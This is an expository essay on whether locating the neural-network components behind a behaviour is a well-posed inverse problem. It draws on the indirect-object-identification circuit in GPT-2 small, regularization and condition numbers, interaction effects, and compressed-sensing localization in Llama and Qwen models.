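# Is Locating the Components Behind a Model Behavior a Well-Posed Inverse Problem?

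## What a well-posed localization problem would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the parts inside it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down what each part is for. So researchers work backwards from a behavior to find the parts that produce it, then publish a list of those parts. A localization claim is a statement that a named set of parts produces, or contributes to, a named behavior. Much of the interest in such claims comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers' hope that knowing the inner workings will help them detect and control dangerous behavior.

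Locating the components behind a model behavior is what mathematicians call an inverse problem, which means working back from observed effects to their unknown cause. An inverse problem is well posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. This test needs some adapting for neural networks because the unknown is a set of components rather than a number or an image.

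### One behavior in one small model

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and one MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any part a researcher can change on its own: a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a learned feature, or a connection between two of these.

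Given "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the same task because a one-token answer is easy to score and there is earlier work to compare with, but it reports an accuracy of only about 80%. What counts as the behavior depends on how it is measured. The prompts and the scoring probably explain the gap between the two results, since beating one rival name is easier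 than beating every other token.

Wang and colleagues attributed the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 heads. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to produce a behavior. In their account, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer the final heads, called "name movers", away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

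Claims like this rest mainly on ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's usual average output. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Averaging keeps what the sentences share (that a name appears in a given position) and removes what varies (which name it is).

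Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on a contrasting input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of France while one component's output is taken from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, the component carries information about the country. The patch does not test for anything the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

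To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behavior. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model. Wang and colleagues found that the two differ by 0.46, so their circuit keeps 87% of the original 3.56. But they ablated only heads, so the 87% reflects the circuit's 26 heads together with all the MLP blocks. The model can't do the task at all with every MLP block after the first layer switched off.

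Finally, a circuit is minimal if removing any one of its parts stops it from working. A minimal circuit need not be the smallest one that works.

### Hadamard's conditions, translated

The three-part test goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009), his 1902 version required only that a solution exist for arbitrary data and be unique. His later work, from 1923, stressed that the solution must also depend continuously on the data, because measurements always contain errors, and a solution that tiny errors can change drastically is effectively unknown. Richard Courant later combined the three requirements.

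Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write an inverse problem as $f = Au$, where $u$ is the unknown, $A$ the forward process and $f$ the data. In a CT scan, $u$ is the map of densities inside the body, $A$ is the passage of X-rays through it from many directions, and $f$ is the drop in X-ray intensity that the detectors measure. A problem is ill posed if it fails any of the three conditions. Existence fails when noise pushes $f$ outside anything that $A$ could have produced, so that no $u$ fits. Uniqueness fails in coherent diffraction imaging, where a detector records only the intensity of the wave scattered by a tiny sample, because sliding the sample sideways leaves the recorded pattern unchanged. Stability fails in ordinary differentiation. Adding a ripple $\delta \sin(2\pi kx)$ to a curve moves the curve by at most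 $\delta$ but changes its slope by up to $2\pi k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $k = 1000$, a ripple too small to see on a plot changes the slope by up to about 63.

Localization fits this template. The unknown is a subset of components. The data are scores that measure how strongly the model favored Mary over John for each prompt and each intervention tested. The forward process is running the model with a chosen set of components ablated.

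Existence is trivial without further requirements, because the whole network is always perfectly faithful to itself. The condition only rules anything out once the analyst specifies how faithful and how small the set of components must be. The 26 heads qualify if they must recover 85% of the original logit difference, but not if they must recover 90%. More fundamentally, a solution may not exist because heads may be the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into heads or neurons, since a single head or neuron often takes part in several unrelated jobs. If the machinery for a behavior is spread across parts of many heads, no short list of heads will describe it well.

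The solution is unique if only one subset passes. Explanations that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence form an equivalence class, and a unique solution is the only member of its class.

Stability needs the most translation to apply to circuits. Almasy points out that "close" has no meaning until someone defines a distance. For sets of parts, a common choice is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so 1 means identical and 0 means disjoint. The smallest possible change to a set is adding or removing one part, so continuity, taken literally, would require that a small enough change in the data leave the circuit exactly as it was. Any rule with a cutoff violates this requirement somewhere. If the rule keeps heads with an effect above 0.10, a head that measures 0.101 on one batch of prompts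 and 0.099 on the next is included for the first batch and excluded for the second.

A more useful version measures how many parts change under disturbances of realistic size. Barez and colleagues name the obvious ones: different random seeds, paraphrased prompts, and small changes to the method's settings. Classical theory also allows a status between well posed and ill posed. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (Leonov and Lukyanenko, 2026) calls a problem conditionally well posed if its solutions are stable once they are restricted to a smaller set. A limit on circuit size is a restriction of that general sort, but whether it adds any stability needs to be tested.

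### Two heads, by hand

Suppose only two heads, A and B, are candidates, and the score is 1 if the model answers "Mary" and 0 otherwise. In one model either head can produce the answer alone, while another model needs both heads to produce it.

| Heads left intact | Score if either head is enough | Score if the answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
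| neither | 0 | 0 |

In the model in which either head is enough, ablating A alone leaves the score at 1, so A's measured effect is 0. The same goes for B. An analyst who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But because the score stays at 1 when A is kept and B is ablated, {A} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because ablating A as well drops the score to 0. The same reasoning applies to {B}, so the two circuits are both perfectly faithful and minimal, yet their Jaccard index is 0. The pair {A, B} is also faithful, but it isn't minimal because either head can be removed.

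In the model that needs both heads, ablating either one reduces the score from 1 to 0. Neither {A} nor {B} works alone, and {A, B} is the only circuit.

Barez and colleagues define a necessity score, the share of performance lost when a set of components is ablated, and a sufficiency score, the share that remains when only that set is active. Head A has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1 when either head is enough, and necessity 1 and sufficiency 0 when both are required. In both cases, A is "important" by one score and unimportant by the other.

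In another possible model, A and B are both idle and the answer comes from somewhere else. Ablating either head alone has no effect there, just as in the redundant model. Ablating one head at a time therefore leaves the two models in the same equivalence class, no matter how many prompts the analyst adds. Ablating both heads together separates them, because the score falls to 0 in the redundant model and stays at 1 in the idle one.

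After the analyst has run every possible ablation of these two heads, {A} and {B} still tie. The usual prior, a preference for fewer components, can't break the tie because each circuit has one component, so the instruction "find the minimal sufficient circuit" has two correct answers.

One response is to change the instruction. Wang and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, two identical circuits running in parallel, and they want an explanation to include both. Their completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same parts are ablated from each. {A} fails because ablating A leaves that circuit empty while the full model still has B. {A, B} passes, and it is also minimal under their looser definition, which requires only that each part matter after some other parts have been removed, so the redundant model has exactly one answer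 under these rules.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies between circuit and model, but a greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The published circuit therefore falls well short of the criterion that would have made the answer unique, as the paper acknowledges.

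The team also observed redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight of these "backup name movers" and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random. The backup heads match heads A and B only loosely, because they do not normally move the name to the output. The faithfulness score can't settle whether a circuit for the undamaged model should include them, since a simpler circuit that left them out scored comparably to the full 26-head circuit.

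### What full access does and does not settle

Most inverse problems are hard because the object can't be observed directly. Almasy works on electrical impedance tomography, in which electrodes on the surface of a body inject currents and record voltages, and the analyst infers the conductivity inside. Geophysicists use the same technique underground, and imaging a brain from outside the skull poses a similar problem. If the conductivity depends on direction, surface readings can't determine it even in principle, because certain distortions of the interior leave every reading unchanged. Still, there is one actual interior, which someone could in principle examine by drilling or surgery.

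Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record every activation (the numbers that components output on a given input), repeat a run exactly and overwrite any value along the way. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access as "simply not possible in biological systems". Almasy sorts problems about a system into computing its output, recovering its input, and identifying its parameters. For GPT-2 small, researchers can compute the output by running the model, they typed the input themselves, and anyone can download the file of parameters. They still lack a description that is much shorter than that file but correct about the behavior.

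There may be several such descriptions. When two circuits both pass, neither has to be wrong, whereas one of two candidate images of a chest must be. An explanation is still false if it contradicts the four scores in the table, which are facts about the redundant model. But those scores don't determine which single subset to choose.

### Four questions that share a name

"Which parts produce this behavior?" can mean at least four things, and they are not equally well posed.

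The narrowest is the effect of one component on one input. Barez and colleagues define it as a difference between two runs:

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $M$ the score, and the second run replaces the output of the components $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h$. Once the analyst fixes the score and the reference value, the answer exists, is unique, and comes out the same every time. Computing it is a forward problem and requires no inversion.

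An effect map lists each component's estimated contribution to an output, here averaged over many inputs. Analysts can compute these averages directly for a fixed list of prompts and use ordinary statistics to estimate them for a wider population. The task becomes an inverse problem when they infer the map from a limited set of interventions, and null spaces and conditioning then matter. Even a correct map can mislead. For example, a head that adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0. In the redundant model, the map from single ablations accurately assigns 0 to both A and B, but this doesn't help anyone find the circuit.

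Asking for the circuit means asking for a selection of components, and this is the first point at which uniqueness is seriously in doubt. The scope of the selection also matters. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that seeks a circuit for a capability, as exercised by a whole dataset, from work that traces the model's decision on a particular query. If half the prompts depended on head A alone and half on head B alone, each query would have a circuit of one head and the dataset would have a circuit of two, but the two results would not conflict.

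The algorithm is the procedure that the circuit carries out, and a list of heads does not determine it. Wang and colleagues describe the IOI task with the rule "choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", but they describe the circuit as collecting the names, dropping any that occur twice, and outputting what remains. The two rules always agree on the standard prompts. Adding a sentence about Mary having a good day makes both names occur twice, so the subject rule still gives the correct answer, Mary, while the duplicate rule leaves no name to output. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of standard prompts. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone does not explain the errors. Duplicate detection clearly matters, but the model still preferred Mary about three times in four, so dropping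 duplicates can't be the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

Conversely, different components can carry out the same step of an algorithm. Within the same circuit, two kinds of head signal that a name is a repeat, but they use different mechanisms. One kind attends to the earlier occurrence of the name, while the other attends to the word just after it, using information that an earlier head left there.

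### Non-identifiability and instability

Suppose that a discovery method returns {A} on Monday and {B} on Tuesday. There are two quite different reasons why this might happen.

The circuit may not be identifiable. A circuit is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In the redundant model, the evidence determines the four scores but not whether the circuit is {A} or {B}, and adding more prompts only makes the tie between them more exact.

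A circuit can also be identifiable while its estimate is unstable. Suppose the analyst wants the single head with the larger average effect, and the true values are 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, so the right answer is A. If each prompt gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors for the two heads are independent, then an estimate from 100 prompts will put the heads in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the error rate falls to about one in 400. Even with 100 prompts, each head's estimated average is typically within about 0.1 of the true value. But because the analyst must report a single head, an error that small can change the reported circuit from {A} to {B}, and those two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.

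The two cases look alike but need very different remedies. More data fixes the unstable estimate, but the tie between {A} and {B} requires a different kind of experiment, an added assumption, or a question that allows more than one answer.

Neither uniqueness nor stability implies the other. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) points out that a system of linear equations can have exactly one solution and still be ill posed for practical purposes, because small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. A result can also be stable without being unique. In the redundant model, a discovery method that breaks ties alphabetically will return {A} every time, even though {B} passes all the same tests.

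## Recovering component effects from interventions

An analyst can build an effect map by changing one component at a time and measuring the effect, but this can take a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open language model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them individually takes 1,024 rounds of evaluation, and a search over neurons or connections takes far more. Analysts can avoid most of this work by changing several components at once and working out the separate effects from the totals. The task is then a classical inverse problem, which may have no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes greatly with small measurement errors.

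Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes the problem as

$$\tilde y = Ax + w$$

Each row of $A$ records which components the analyst changed in one experiment, and how strongly. The vector $x$ is the effect map, $\tilde y$ holds the measured changes in the output, and $w$ is everything the linear prediction misses. An experiment that changes only heads 2 and 5, with strengths $a_2$ and $a_5$, should move the output by $a_2x_2 + a_5x_5$. The analyst sees only the total, and needs experiments that change the heads in other proportions to separate the two effects.

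Patching one component at a time gives rows with a single nonzero entry, so each reading directly measures one component's effect. Attribution patching estimates every entry of $x$ from gradients with one backward pass, but the estimates hold only for vanishingly small changes.

### Too few equations

Suppose an experiment changes heads 1 and 2 together and the output moves by 2, so $x_1 + x_2 = 2$. The effects could be (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3), because raising one effect and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the reading. The set of changes that leave the reading the same is called the null space of $A$, and here it consists of all multiples of (1, −1). Repeating the experiment reduces the noise in the reading but doesn't change the null space. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) states the general result that a system with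 more unknowns than equations may have infinitely many solutions.

The usual remedy is regularization, which *The regularized tau estimator* (2016) describes as adding prior information about the solution. The result depends on what information the analyst adds. Minimizing the sum of squares gives (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0). Minimizing the number of active components gives (2, 0) or (0, 2), with no reason to choose one over the other. Minimizing the sum of absolute values leaves many solutions tied, because that sum is 2 for every split without a negative entry, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.3, 1.7).

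Sparse recovery, the search for solutions with few active components, still relies heavily on absolute values. Minimizing the number of nonzero entries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Minimizing the sum of absolute values is tractable and gives the same solution under certain conditions. The lasso, a standard method of this kind, minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on that sum. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that, for almost all readings, the lasso solution is unique only if the columns of $A$ for the components in contention are linearly independent. Heads 1 and 2 fail that condition because their columns are identical. *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in $\ell_1$ minimization* (2012) points out that, in feature selection, a non-unique solution leaves it ambiguous which features matter.

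Even a unique solution can be arbitrary, because it can depend on a 1% difference in how hard the heads are pushed. If the analyst pushes head 2 one percent harder than head 1, and the output moves by 2.02, the equation becomes $x_1 + 1.01x_2 = 2.02$. The solution with the smallest absolute sum is now unique and assigns the whole effect to head 2, because (0, 2) has a sum of 2 while (2.02, 0) has a sum of 2.02. If the analyst had instead pushed head 1 one percent harder and obtained the same reading, the solution would have assigned the whole effect to head 1.

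### Nearly identical equations

A second experiment can remove the null space and still leave the analyst badly off. Take the two equations

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad x_1 + 1.01x_2 = 2.01$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $0.01x_2 = 0.01$, so the only solution is (1, 1). If the second reading is 2.02 instead, subtracting gives $x_2 = 2$ and the only solution is (0, 2). An error of half a percent in the second reading moves the entire effect to head 2.

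The condition number measures this sensitivity. Schönlieb and Shumaylov define it as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $A$ to the smallest, and here it is about 402. Raising both effects together changes the readings a lot (an eigenvalue of about 2.005), while raising one and lowering the other changes them very little (about 0.005). To recover that small change, the analyst has to divide by 0.005, which multiplies any error in it by 200. The solution still depends continuously on the data, so Hadamard's third condition holds, and errors of one part in a million would do little harm. However, meeting that condition does not protect the solution against realistic noise.

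Tikhonov regularization stabilizes the answer by minimizing

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda\|x\|^2$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the readings and the second penalizes large effects. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

| $\lambda$ | Effects if the readings are 2 and 2.01 | Effects if the readings are 2 and 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 0.000001 | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.039, 1.962) |
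| 0.01 | (0.995, 1.000) | (0.995, 1.005) |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the change in the second reading hardly affects the answer. But if head 2 produces the whole effect and 2.02 is the exact reading, the stable answer, (0.995, 1.005), is badly wrong, even though it reproduces both readings to within 0.01.

The accuracy of the readings determines which row of the table to believe. Leonov and Lukyanenko describe a theorem called the Bakushinsky veto, which establishes that no method can guarantee a stable solution to an ill-posed problem unless it explicitly uses the error level in the data. The theorem covers strictly ill-posed problems, including systems with a null space, but the practical lesson also applies to the nearly identical equations. An analyst whose readings are accurate to 0.0001 should choose a tiny $\lambda$ and report that head 2 dominates. If the readings are accurate only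 to 0.02, the two columns of the table describe the same evidence.

### Priors and what they add

Regularization also has a probabilistic interpretation, which Schönlieb and Shumaylov cover under the name of maximum a posteriori estimation. Suppose the analyst initially treats the two effects as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After an exact reading of $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, the most probable pair is (1, 1), which is also the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The full posterior distribution also includes the remaining uncertainty. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ still has a standard deviation of about 1.41, the same as before the experiment, so the equal split comes entirely from the prior.

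A prior can introduce structure that looks like a finding. Seismic tomographers, who map the Earth's interior from earthquake waves, often damp their solutions by pulling every unknown toward zero except where the data require another value. According to *Nonlinear regularization techniques for seismic tomography* (2008), this is generally a bad choice because it tends to introduce structures that reflect where the rays traveled. Similarly, Tikhonov regularization assigns an effect of exactly 0 to an attention head that no experiment changed, so on a heat map that head looks the same as one that the analyst tested and found to have no effect.

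Backus (1988) warns in *Confidence Set Inference with a Prior Quadratic Bound* that turning a limit on the unknown into a probability distribution adds information that nobody had. Backus's result concerns unknowns with infinitely many dimensions, but something similar happens with 1,000 heads. An analyst who knows only that the squared effects add up to no more than about 1,100 might model the effects as independent normal draws with variance 1. That model also makes a total below 850 extremely unlikely, though the analyst had no grounds for ruling out a small total.

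A restriction helps most when it rules out differences in the effects that barely change the readings. If the analyst knows that heads 1 and 2 have equal effects, each effect is half the total and can be calculated from the first reading alone. An error of 0.01 in that reading becomes an error of 0.005 in each effect, so the problem is conditionally well posed. Knowing that only one head is active helps less, because the first reading still allows both (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second reading should be 2.00 in the first case and 2.02 in the second, so it separates them only if its error stays below 0.01.

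### Reporting only what the readings fix

Backus and Gilbert (1970) took a more modest approach in geophysics. They started from measurements of the whole Earth, such as its mass, moment of inertia and vibration frequencies. They showed that some finite sets of these measurements determine averages of the Earth's structure around a given depth, but not the fine detail. Averaging over a narrower range of depths made the error larger.

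In the two-head example, the sum corresponds to the average. It is 2 whether the solution is (1, 1) or (0, 2). An error of 0.01 in the first reading changes the sum by 0.01, while an error of that size in either reading changes each separate effect by about 1. Backus shows that in linear problems, the data can determine a property of the unknown if that property is a linear combination of the measured quantities. Otherwise, the data alone place no limit on it. The single effect $x_1$ is not a multiple of $x_1 + x_2$, so the first reading allows $x_1$ to be a million if $x_2$ is about minus a million.

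The method estimates each quantity with a weighted sum of the readings, $\sum_i a_i y_i$, choosing the weights so that the sum measures something as close as possible to what the analyst wants. The original version did not deal with ill-conditioning, according to *Approaches to the Inverse Fourier Transformation with Limited and Discrete Data* (2025), so later users added a penalty on noise. Mag, Zaroli and Koelemeijer (2025), in *Bridging the gap between SOLA and deterministic linear inferences*, describe a modern variant that returns one value and a "resolving kernel", the weighting that shows which average the value represents. For a network, an analyst following this practice would report that heads 1 and 2 together contribute 2, without dividing that total between them.

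An analyst can add a bound to learn about head 1 alone. If $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is at most 10, then $x_1$ lies between −1 and 3. Mag and colleagues observe that people tend to see such a bound as a strong assumption but readily accept least-squares regularization, which is stricter because it selects a single solution. Whether a bound leaves a useful range depends on the case. Backus used a limit based on the heat flowing out of the Earth to study the magnetic field at the edge of the core. The limit was too weak to determine the field at single points, but it determined averages over discs.

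Mag and colleagues also note that these methods apply only to linear or weakly nonlinear problems. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not linear, so how useful the methods are for localization depends on how large $w$ is.

### Why the choice of intervention changes the error

In a textbook problem, noise arrives after the analyst has chosen the measurements and has nothing to do with that choice. Erramilli shows that interventions on a network break this assumption. The measured response is

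$$\tilde y(a) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[f_c(h_c + \varepsilon D_c a) - f_c(h_c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is a prompt, $h_c$ is the model's activations on it, and $f_c$ is the output score computed from those activations. The mask $a$ lists the strength of the push on each component. $D_c$ turns those strengths into a change in the activations, and $\varepsilon$ sets its overall size. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ puts large and small pushes on the same scale. The unknown $x_i$ is the average slope of the output with respect to component $i$.

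For a smooth output score, a Taylor expansion splits the response into a straight-line part, which equals $a^\top x$, and a remainder. The remainder and the measurement errors together satisfy

$$|w| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_c\|D_c a\|^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

The first term comes from curvature. $L$ limits how sharply the response bends, and a larger push lets the response depart further from a straight line. In the second term, $\tau$ is any error in the raw change in output, which is magnified when the analyst divides by a small $\varepsilon$. The last term, $\nu$, is the sampling error that remains after the division. If the curvature term equals $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ is 0.01, a push of size $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a combined error of at most 0.2 from the first two terms. Making the push ten times larger or smaller raises that limit to 1.01.

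The mask also enters the bound through $\|D_c a\|^2$. A mask that changes ten heads at full strength usually moves the activations further than a mask that changes one, which makes the curvature term in the bound larger. The set of masks also determines the condition number of $A$, which controls how much the solving step magnifies errors. A design that covers many components quickly may therefore increase both the curvature term and the magnification of errors. Erramilli offers the bound as a guide to design but did not measure its constants in a real model.

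### Effects that appear only in pairs

Single ablations can't detect some effects, as in the redundant two-head model. Erramilli proves the corresponding result for gradients and single-component measurements. If two components have zero effect separately, this evidence can't determine whether they interact, even if more of the same measurements make the two estimates more precise.

The repair is to give each pair its own unknown. The prediction becomes

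$$\tilde y(a) \approx \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \Gamma_{ij}$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the extra response when components $i$ and $j$ change together. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads this adds 10,296 unknowns. It also creates new null spaces. If every mask either changes both heads at full strength or leaves both alone, then $a_i$, $a_j$ and $a_i a_j$ are always equal, and no calculation can tell two separate effects from one interaction.

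Erramilli tested the repair on an artificial response function with 64 components and four planted terms, at least one of them a pure interaction. The components and their pairs made 2,080 candidate terms. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variation in responses to new masks, even with 256 measurements and little noise. A sparse method that included pairs found the planted terms and predicted new responses accurately with 64 to 72 measurements, whereas testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016. A common rule of thumb for sparse recovery gives about 25 measurements, so the method needed nearly three times as many, even though the function was built to be sparse.

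As Erramilli added noise in the same experiment, the method continued to identify the correct pairs after its predictions had deteriorated, so it could find components even when it estimated their effects poorly. Another test changed an irrelevant component in the same pattern as a real one across the masks used for fitting, so both explained the readings equally well. New masks that broke this pattern suppressed the false candidate by removing a direction that the original masks had left in the null space.

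### Results on trained models

The first trained model in Erramilli's study is a small transformer trained to predict symbols from two independent hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose internal states can be observed only through the symbols they emit. The study divided the transformer into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and text position, and measured each component's effect individually to obtain a reference map. It then estimated the map from 12 joint measurements using orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a sparse solution by adding one component at a time. The estimate correlated with the reference at 0.989 and explained 93.5% of the variance in responses to new masks. Ridge regression, the form of Tikhonov regularization used in statistics, needed 32 joint measurements to predict as well, as many as testing each component individually. Sparse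 recovery needed fewer because the map was concentrated, with four components accounting for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects.

Gradients predicted the model's response to moderate pushes well but overestimated its response to larger ones. At the larger of two tested sizes, the gradient map explained 81.8% of the variance in new responses. Multiplying the entire map by one fitted number raised this to 96.0%, close to the 96.9% that sparse recovery achieved. Eight extra measurements were enough to get most of that gain. Nearly all of the curvature error was therefore in the map's overall scale, and an analyst has no reason to add interactions when rescaling the map corrects the error.

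Interactions did matter in GPT-2 small. Erramilli returned to indirect object identification and took three groups of heads from earlier work: three name movers, their eight backups and two negative name movers, which lower the score of names that other heads have copied. Averaged over eight prompt formats, ablating the name movers reduced the correct name's lead by 0.304 logits, while ablating the negative heads increased it by 2.270. If those effects simply added, ablating both groups would raise the lead by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. This is probably because the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone, so removing them raises the lead much less.

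A second experiment tested whether this interaction helps predict new interventions. It ablated 239 subsets of the 13 heads and fitted models to some subsets to predict the rest. A model that added up a separate contribution from each group was wrong by 0.386 logits on average. Including the interaction between name movers and negative heads cut the error to 0.259, whereas including the one between name movers and their backups cut it only to 0.377. These results cover one prompt format and groups of heads that earlier researchers had identified. They don't identify any specific pair of interacting heads, and the ablations of whole groups also left a three-way effect that no combination of pairwise interactions explained.

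On Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger open model, the simpler, additive description was enough. Erramilli chose eight directions in the model's activations, one at each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The measured output was the model's preference for beginning its reply with a refusal. An additive map with 20 fitted numbers explained 98.29% of the variance in responses to new combinations of pushes along these directions at a new strength. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions raised this to 98.35% but made the average error very slightly worse. The 95% interval for the relative improvement ran from −3.56% to 5.65%, so its upper end slightly exceeded the 5% that Erramilli had set in advance as large enough to matter. The additive map's accuracy doesn't show which parts of Qwen produce refusals, since other directions might have predicted them equally well.

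### What the measurements leave open

Before estimating an effect map, the analyst must choose a basis, the set of coordinates used to describe the network, such as heads, MLP blocks or learned features. Erramilli showed that this choice matters using Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. One program detected the letter A followed by the letter B. In a basis that included the "AB" detector, an additive map explained the output perfectly. With only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B" as coordinates, an additive map explained about half of the detector's variance, and adding the product of the two made the fit perfect again.

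The network and its computation were the same in both cases, so the number of active components and whether they interact depend on the basis the analyst chose before taking any measurements. A mechanism that occupies one coordinate in one basis may be spread over many in another. Preferring fewer components can therefore favor different mechanisms in different bases. Because model responses alone can't determine the right basis, the choice of basis is an assumption of the analysis, like the prior.

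Being able to control a behavior doesn't establish how the model produces it. In the small transformer, the intervention was meant to change one hidden process, the target, and leave the other alone. Erramilli deliberately steered with a mixture of the two. The squared error on the target fell from 25.02 to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved by a clean intervention, but movement in the other process roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who looked only at the target would have concluded that the intervention had found the right internal quantity.

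The map also depends on the prompts, since its entries are averages over them. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, collecting more prompts from the same mixture makes these averages more precise but doesn't separate the mechanisms. An effect map therefore needs a stated prompt distribution.

### Five heads out of a thousand

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from few measurements, to six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their method assumes that only a few heads matter much for a given task and that the effect of ablating several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

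For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, they made 100 test runs on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each run set the output of about 2% of the heads, or about 20, to zero. The design ablated each head about equally often, which meant only about two runs per head. They then used the lasso to estimate how ablating each head affects accuracy, and ablated the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. They compared this with a greedy search, which tests every head, removes the most important one and repeats until it has removed five, and with a single pass that tests every head once.

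| Method | Test runs, mathematics | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test runs, programming | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 5,120 | 20.0 |
| Single pass | 1,024 | 47.9 | 1,024 | 17.0 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 | 48.4 | 200 | 16.0 |

Before ablation, the model answered 78.5% of the mathematics questions and 58.4% of the programming questions correctly. Over three random seeds, ablating the selected heads lowered mathematics accuracy by an average of 40.6 points, while general language benchmarks fell by about 1 point. Ablating five randomly chosen heads lowered mathematics accuracy by about 6 points. The method does reduce the number of test runs, but by less than it appears from the table, because Bair and colleagues also tried other run counts and ablation rates and kept the setting whose heads did the most damage.

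The methods agree much more on how far the score drops than on which heads to ablate. For mathematics, every method found head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, and ablating those two lowered the score by about 35 points. Earlier research had linked them to reading the two numbers in an arithmetic problem, which is good independent evidence that they matter. The five-head lists from greedy search and compressed sensing shared only those two, for a Jaccard index of 0.25. For programming, the two lists shared one head, an index of 0.11, even though ablating either list lowered the score by a similar amount. Compressed sensing also agreed poorly with the single-pass ranking, recovering on average a third of that ranking's top five heads with 100 runs and about half with 300. The team attributes this to the remaining heads having small effects, which are hard to rank. That explanation fits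 the mathematics results, where two heads account for most of the drop, and it means that a list of five is partly arbitrary.

Additivity is harder to defend. Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise and justify the approximation by the damage that ablating their chosen heads causes. This can confirm that the chosen heads matter, but it can't reveal heads that were wrongly left out. For example, if two heads can each do the same job alone, the damage appears only when both are ablated. With 2% of heads ablated in each run, that happens about once in 2,500 runs, so the chance of seeing it in 100 runs is only about 4%. The lasso would almost certainly give both heads an effect near zero.

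The team compared compressed sensing with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions. Using 500 runs, ProxySPEX found heads responsible for a 41.9-point drop in mathematics, against 41.1 points for compressed sensing with 300 runs. But to limit computation, the team confined ProxySPEX to three layers and gave it a tenth of the runs that its developers had used for a search of that size. The comparison shows that an additive search with fewer runs can find heads that cause a similar drop, but leaves open how many interactions it misses.

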